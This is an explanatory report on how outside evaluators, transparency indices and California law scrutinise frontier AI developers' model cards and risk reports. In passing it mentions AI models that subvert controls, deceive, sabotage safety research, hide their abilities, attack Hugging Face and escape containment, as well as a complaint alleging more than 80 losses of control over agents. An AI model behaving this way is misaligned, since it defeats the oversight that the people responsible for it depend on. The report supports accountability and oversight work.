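- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of its team as six and the length of the pilot as four months.
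- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, starting in early December.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

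Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to public scrutiny. The other three could tell outsiders a good deal, depending on what they can publish.

#### Access and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce staff will see raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety case documents and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, covers computing costs and provides equipment, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

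If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or take a concern directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's executives cannot keep a damaging finding from the people who oversee them.

The public will see less because Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, however serious the results are. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that attacked Hugging Face, so a similar finding today might reach the committee but not the public.

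#### What employees tell assessors

Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But some of the most important information in a company is hard to confirm in any other way. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo might have no document that proves it.

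OpenAI also restricts testers' contact with its employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee with a complaint hesitate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

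OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. These are fair points about a first attempt, but the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

#### Conflicts of interest and delays before publication

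OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cool-off periods, and the time between a finding and its publication. Conflicts are a practical problem because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a tester who hopes to work for a developer may judge it too leniently.

Delaying publication is easier to justify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include allowing time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. But the delay should have a fixed end, or a company that is slow to fix a weakness can also keep it from being published.

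### Who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires the company to obtain a full external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.

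Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare a report significantly redacted. The trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, can also request a review at any time.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need expertise in dangerous capabilities and in how tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation's revenue and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

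Reviewers receive nearly the whole report. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or keep its legal rights, and may not withhold material just because it fears leaks. Reviewers then publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether the missing material matters to any disagreement. They must keep confidential details secret but may otherwise criticise Anthropic freely, including for its conduct during the review.

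The external review's weak point is its timing, because reviewers get a Risk Report only after Anthropic's two approvers have accepted it. They receive it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the external review before the board and trust consider the report. Until then, the review will inform the public more than it influences the approval.

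#### What the reviews have found

METR's reviews suggest that access to private material is useful. During the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence, and both sides revised their documents as a result. METR (2026) later reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

The most critical review concerned the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, asked overly coarse questions and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

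METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Publishing both is good practice because a reader who saw only the corrected report and the updated review would not learn what had been wrong.

In its August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

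*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it didn't disclose how close the estimate was to two.

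Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling crosses the threshold for automated research if AI is plausibly responsible for much of it. Anthropic must then get external review of a heavily redacted report. Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, interprets the evidence as showing that Anthropic already has. The dispute over the threshold has had little effect on outside scrutiny so far because Anthropic has been getting reviews voluntarily, but a less willing company could use the same uncertainty to avoid review.

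### METR inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of that acceleration is the clearest test yet of what deep access can achieve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six people could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

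The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A combined index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, that figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

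Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could not veto the conclusions. The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

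That reason is better than most, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would increase the danger. The cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where they are relying on its judgment.

Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed this, along with its own conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. This pressure may be stronger than any contract, because an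 evaluator that loses access to the leading companies can no longer do much of its work.

### Government testers

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and they can draw on specialists in weapons and national security whom a private group could not easily hire. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain led to concrete improvements to its systems.

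In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but their findings often appear as a short passage in the developer's own system card. AISI has also published studies under its own name, including its December 2026 work on monitoring and its investigation of the attacks by Claude Mythos 5.

A government can withhold results for its own reasons. In October 2024, NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the resulting report, finished near the end of the Biden administration. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming administration. The report could have helped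 companies test their own systems, and protecting developers' trade secrets does not seem to have been the reason for withholding it.

### Secrecy and independence

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What testers see | Developer's control over the text | What testers can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's gpt-oss review | A draft paper, details of the data, transcripts | Approval before publication | That they made an edit, and its general subject |
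| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Refused requests, and the effect on conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Redactions; confirmation of what employees say | The effect of redactions and refused confirmations |
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Nearly the whole Risk Report | Confidential details stay secret | Whether the redactions are justified and important |
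| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether conclusions depend on redacted evidence |

Developers have real reasons for caution. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious people, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Sharing secrets with outsiders also gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes nothing sensitive was taken, but treated both incidents as near misses.

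Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work on an unreleased model refer to it by a codename. OpenAI has Transluce work on OpenAI's premises and devices, which should make it harder for material to leak. Security is a reason to control how testers handle information, but it doesn't explain why the developer should decide what they conclude or whether they may say that something was cut.

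Even a trustworthy evaluator cannot replace public evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk from AI is too immature for anyone to "verify" safety as an accountant verifies a balance sheet. Experts disagree about what the evidence means, so other researchers need to see it. METR's estimates at Anthropic support this view, since different reasonable methods produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

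Protecting secrets can also require fewer redactions than developers might fear. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions.

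When a developer and an evaluator disagree about what to cut from a report, someone other than the developer's managers should decide. OpenAI's board committee comes closest to this, although it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. Anthropic's trust could settle these disputes too, since it already approves the reviewers.

Redactions could also expire. Under the terms in one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Companies will want to treat details of their algorithms as trade secrets for much longer, but those details lose value as new models replace old ones. After two years, much of what Anthropic withheld in November 2026 may be of little use to a competitor but could still help researchers check whether METR was right.

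## How well do published documents meet these demands?

Published documents contain plenty of test results but much less about training data, how developers ran the tests, or what result would have changed a decision. Auditors disagree about how serious these gaps are. In December 2025, one group gave xAI 14 points out of 100 for transparency, while another put its documentation at about 80% complete. Much of that difference probably comes from what each group counted.

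### Cards on Hugging Face

The best-known early audit, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often skipped the section on environmental impact and those on limitations and evaluation, which a cautious user needs most.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This suggests that documentation affects which models people choose, though it doesn't show that users understood the models' limitations any better.

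Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that all but two had a card. The problem for popular models is now mostly what the cards contain. The great majority of the site's other models still have no documented evaluation, and discussion of risk is even rarer.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies that develop general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing, 30 on the model and its tests, and 36 on its distribution and use. Two people scored each item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the other 138 items by discussion. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

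The final average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

On average, companies earned 27% of the points for resources, 46% for the model and 49% for distribution and use. They usually published risk evaluations but rarely gave enough detail for an outsider to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

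The item-by-item results show how strict the scoring was. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the sentence from the o3 system card that lists public, partner and user data as sources, but gives it no points because the exact methods were unclear. A sentence about "rigorous filtering" also earned no points. Of the first 28 items, all on data and computing, OpenAI scored on one, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

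The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and left only 9 unchanged. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, mentions the new criteria before reporting that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure; AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

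The number of companies that prepared their own reports also fell, from 14 to seven in a year, and Wan and colleagues had to search for information about the other six. On average, an AI agent that searched alongside them found relevant details they had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed details they had found on 8. If specialists overlook that much, an ordinary customer has little chance of finding it.

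### Why other audits reach different results

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a much cheaper audit, which cost less than $3 in total. Language models collected public documentation for 50 models and scored its completeness by consensus. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Providers lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

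Wan and colleagues scored companies' practices as well as their documents, including where training data came from and who uses the model. A company can therefore have a fairly complete card and still do badly in their index. Automated scoring may also give vague text higher scores, since an answer can look complete without being useful. The two xAI scores don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only one would be badly misled.

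The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, relies on expert judgment. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Two of the six categories are especially relevant to documentation:

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
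| xAI | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

Every company's grade for sharing information was at least as high as its grade for assessing risk. But the information-sharing grade also covers things that have little to do with documentation. Its ten indicators include a company's lobbying on safety rules, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the documents contributed to the grade.

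Another audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the policies that the cards are supposed to follow. It rated 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young field, but a card can hardly show that a model is below a framework's thresholds if the framework leaves them unclear.

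Scores for how well reports on single tests meet a reporting standard are harder to find. The nearest equivalent is *Audit Cards* (2025), which examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems. Most of the reports omitted important context that would take little effort to add, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 model cards from nine developers into trading cards, so that people can compare models and look for gaps in developers' reporting. The set includes nine OpenAI models, seven from Anthropic, two from Google DeepMind and one from xAI. Because the set is a selection, these counts don't show which company documents its models most thoroughly. The format suits quick comparison, but readers can't judge from a trading card whether a safety conclusion is sound.

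### Late and missing documents

Three releases in 2025 drew particular criticism.

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google made the model available in late March and published a card about three weeks later. It explained that the first version was experimental and that a card would follow.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released the model in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
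- **Grok 4.** xAI launched the model in July and published a card about six weeks later. In the meantime, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

Google's explanation is the weakest, because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it. OpenAI's was better, since a model that adds no new dangerous ability may need only a short document. But outsiders can't check that claim unless the developer publishes the comparison.

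In 2026, disputes have mostly been about missing parts of model cards. California's law now requires a transparency report at release, so releasing a model without one has become riskier. A variant can still go undocumented, as the Pro version of GPT-5.4 did. The Future of Life Institute found in its 2026 index that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks. Its reviewers criticised the three for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance.

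### Did OpenAI break California's law?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. In two disputes, The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of failing to do so.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such a model, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

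OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the model's system card.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The article also contrasts the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", with page 29, where it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

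Even if OpenAI had always intended this interpretation, it should have clarified the framework before the launch. A company that interprets an unclear rule while releasing a product has an obvious reason to prefer the interpretation that allows the release. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for large-scale use inside the company.

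#### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute is about information missing from cards. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning it risk tiers from one to three. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations this year.

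OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach.

That is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, Critical. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as a category. Much of the Astra card's long section on alignment and monitoring is relevant to that danger, but OpenAI published no tier showing what it concluded from that material. OpenAI may have assigned a tier privately, in which case it could have published it in one sentence.

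#### What has happened since

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 17 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The case centres on the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

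The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* suggests one reason for that choice was that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules in SB 53. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and has since asked the state for a stronger law.

As of early December, no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on either of the Midas Project's allegations. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card on the day of the lawsuit and again organised the risk assessment around the Preparedness Framework. The dispute over tiers is therefore likely to continue until the attorney general acts or OpenAI changes one of the two frameworks.

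### Recurring faults in the reasoning

A complete card can still contain a bad argument. Three faults come up repeatedly, and each has a clear example from 2026.

#### Results without enough method

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September with results from its alignment tests. Six days later, it added an explanation of which tests it had built after training and how its "honeypot" evaluation, a staged opportunity to misbehave, related to training and to the Hugging Face attack.

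Without this information, readers could easily have misjudged the results. If a model does well in situations like those it trained on, it may only have learned to recognise them. Good behaviour in situations that OpenAI designed afterwards is better evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI deserves credit for fixing the omission quickly and recording the change, but many people read a card only on the day of release.

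#### Conclusions that do not follow from the tests

OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, which measure it indirectly, and that its own experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

These tests could support the conclusion that OpenAI found no sign of long-range autonomy but might have missed it. OpenAI treated them as sufficient grounds for not applying the safeguards. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability, but it makes it more likely. When the tests are this uncertain and the safeguards are meant for models that hide what they can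 do, applying them is the safer choice.

OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing and governance process, and that the Safety Advisory Group was among those who agreed. This reply shows that OpenAI followed a procedure but does little to address the objection about the evidence.

#### Thresholds judged after the fact

In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In one test, teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific scenario with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model.

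No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating the originality of a small variation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He describes such assessments as "a function of vibes", in which the numbers go up and Anthropic then decides whether they have gone up enough. He asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The question is fair, because the estimated time saving rose by almost 80% from one model to the next and readers can't tell whether another rise of that size would matter.

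Mowshowitz adds that this method usually leads to good decisions. Some flexibility may also be justified, because a number chosen in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a developer might train its models to stay just below it. Anthropic could publish a provisional trigger, such as two reports that score above 5 for feasibility, and explain any later decision to depart from it.

He does dispute the same card's decision that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration only days earlier. A trigger defined in advance would have been particularly useful here, because the result was close and Anthropic had a strong interest in it.

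### Do longer cards inform readers better?

Cards have become far longer. According to Workroom Productions, a software-testing consultancy, Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.5 in June 2024 was 6 pages long, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the card for Claude 4, which came between the two, at 122 pages. It had 36 pages on frontier risks and 29 on alignment, but only 2 on evaluations by outsiders.

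Free Systems counts 28,000 words in the card for GPT-6 Astra, about two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. That is reasonable for a regulator or a safety researcher, but too much for a hospital manager who needs to know whether the model gives dangerous medical advice.

Even regular readers of these documents don't read them in full. In his review of the GPT-6.2 card, Mowshowitz says that a lot of material has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks as he would expect, so he tries to skip it. Routine results give investigators a record after an incident, but they also make an unusual finding easier to miss. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the most important qualification about the safeguards was on page 29.

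Nobody appears to have tested whether readers understand a model's risks better after reading a longer card. A fairly simple experiment would give one group the full card and another a two-page summary, then ask both which tests were run without safeguards, what the developer concluded and what evidence would change that conclusion. Until someone does this, the best approach is probably a short summary that gives each conclusion and its weakest assumption, with the detailed results in appendices.

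### Does scoring reward honesty or volume?

How well published documents meet these demands depends on the criteria. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions of their index gave points for information that wasn't useful, such as a vague description of a model's abilities like "text generation". They now ask for the specific abilities that the developer trained the model to improve. The description of o3's training data scored zero, which shows that extra sentences no longer earn points unless they answer the question.

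The index also gives points for some admitted gaps. For example, a company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't know how much energy its training used, as long as it names the supplier that does. However, a company that writes "not disclosed" gets the same zero as one that hides the omission in a vague paragraph. The explicit statement is more helpful to readers, and the index could give it a half-point with little downside.

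Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length with the scorers also did considerably better. An index should encourage such effort to some extent, since the discussions led to new disclosures, but rewarding it also favours companies with staff to spare.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes scoring individual safety claims instead of whole companies. Each claim is scored from 0 to 4 in each of eight weighted categories, with the greatest weight on safeguards and residual risk. A separate label of high, medium or low records how much confidence the public evidence deserves. Redacted material can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why.

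In a worked example, Samadi scores OpenAI's promise to publish test results and its reasoning for major deployments. The promise gets 3 out of 4 for scope, because OpenAI partly decides which deployments count as major, and 2 for evidence, because it covers results but not methods. This is one person's framework applied to one passage, so others may score it differently. The separate label is still a good idea, because it stops a well-organised document from earning a high mark for evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

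An audit of published text cannot show whether the text is true. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has decided the case yet. If the allegations are correct, an auditor who relied only on OpenAI's published statements would have credited it with safeguards that were failing.
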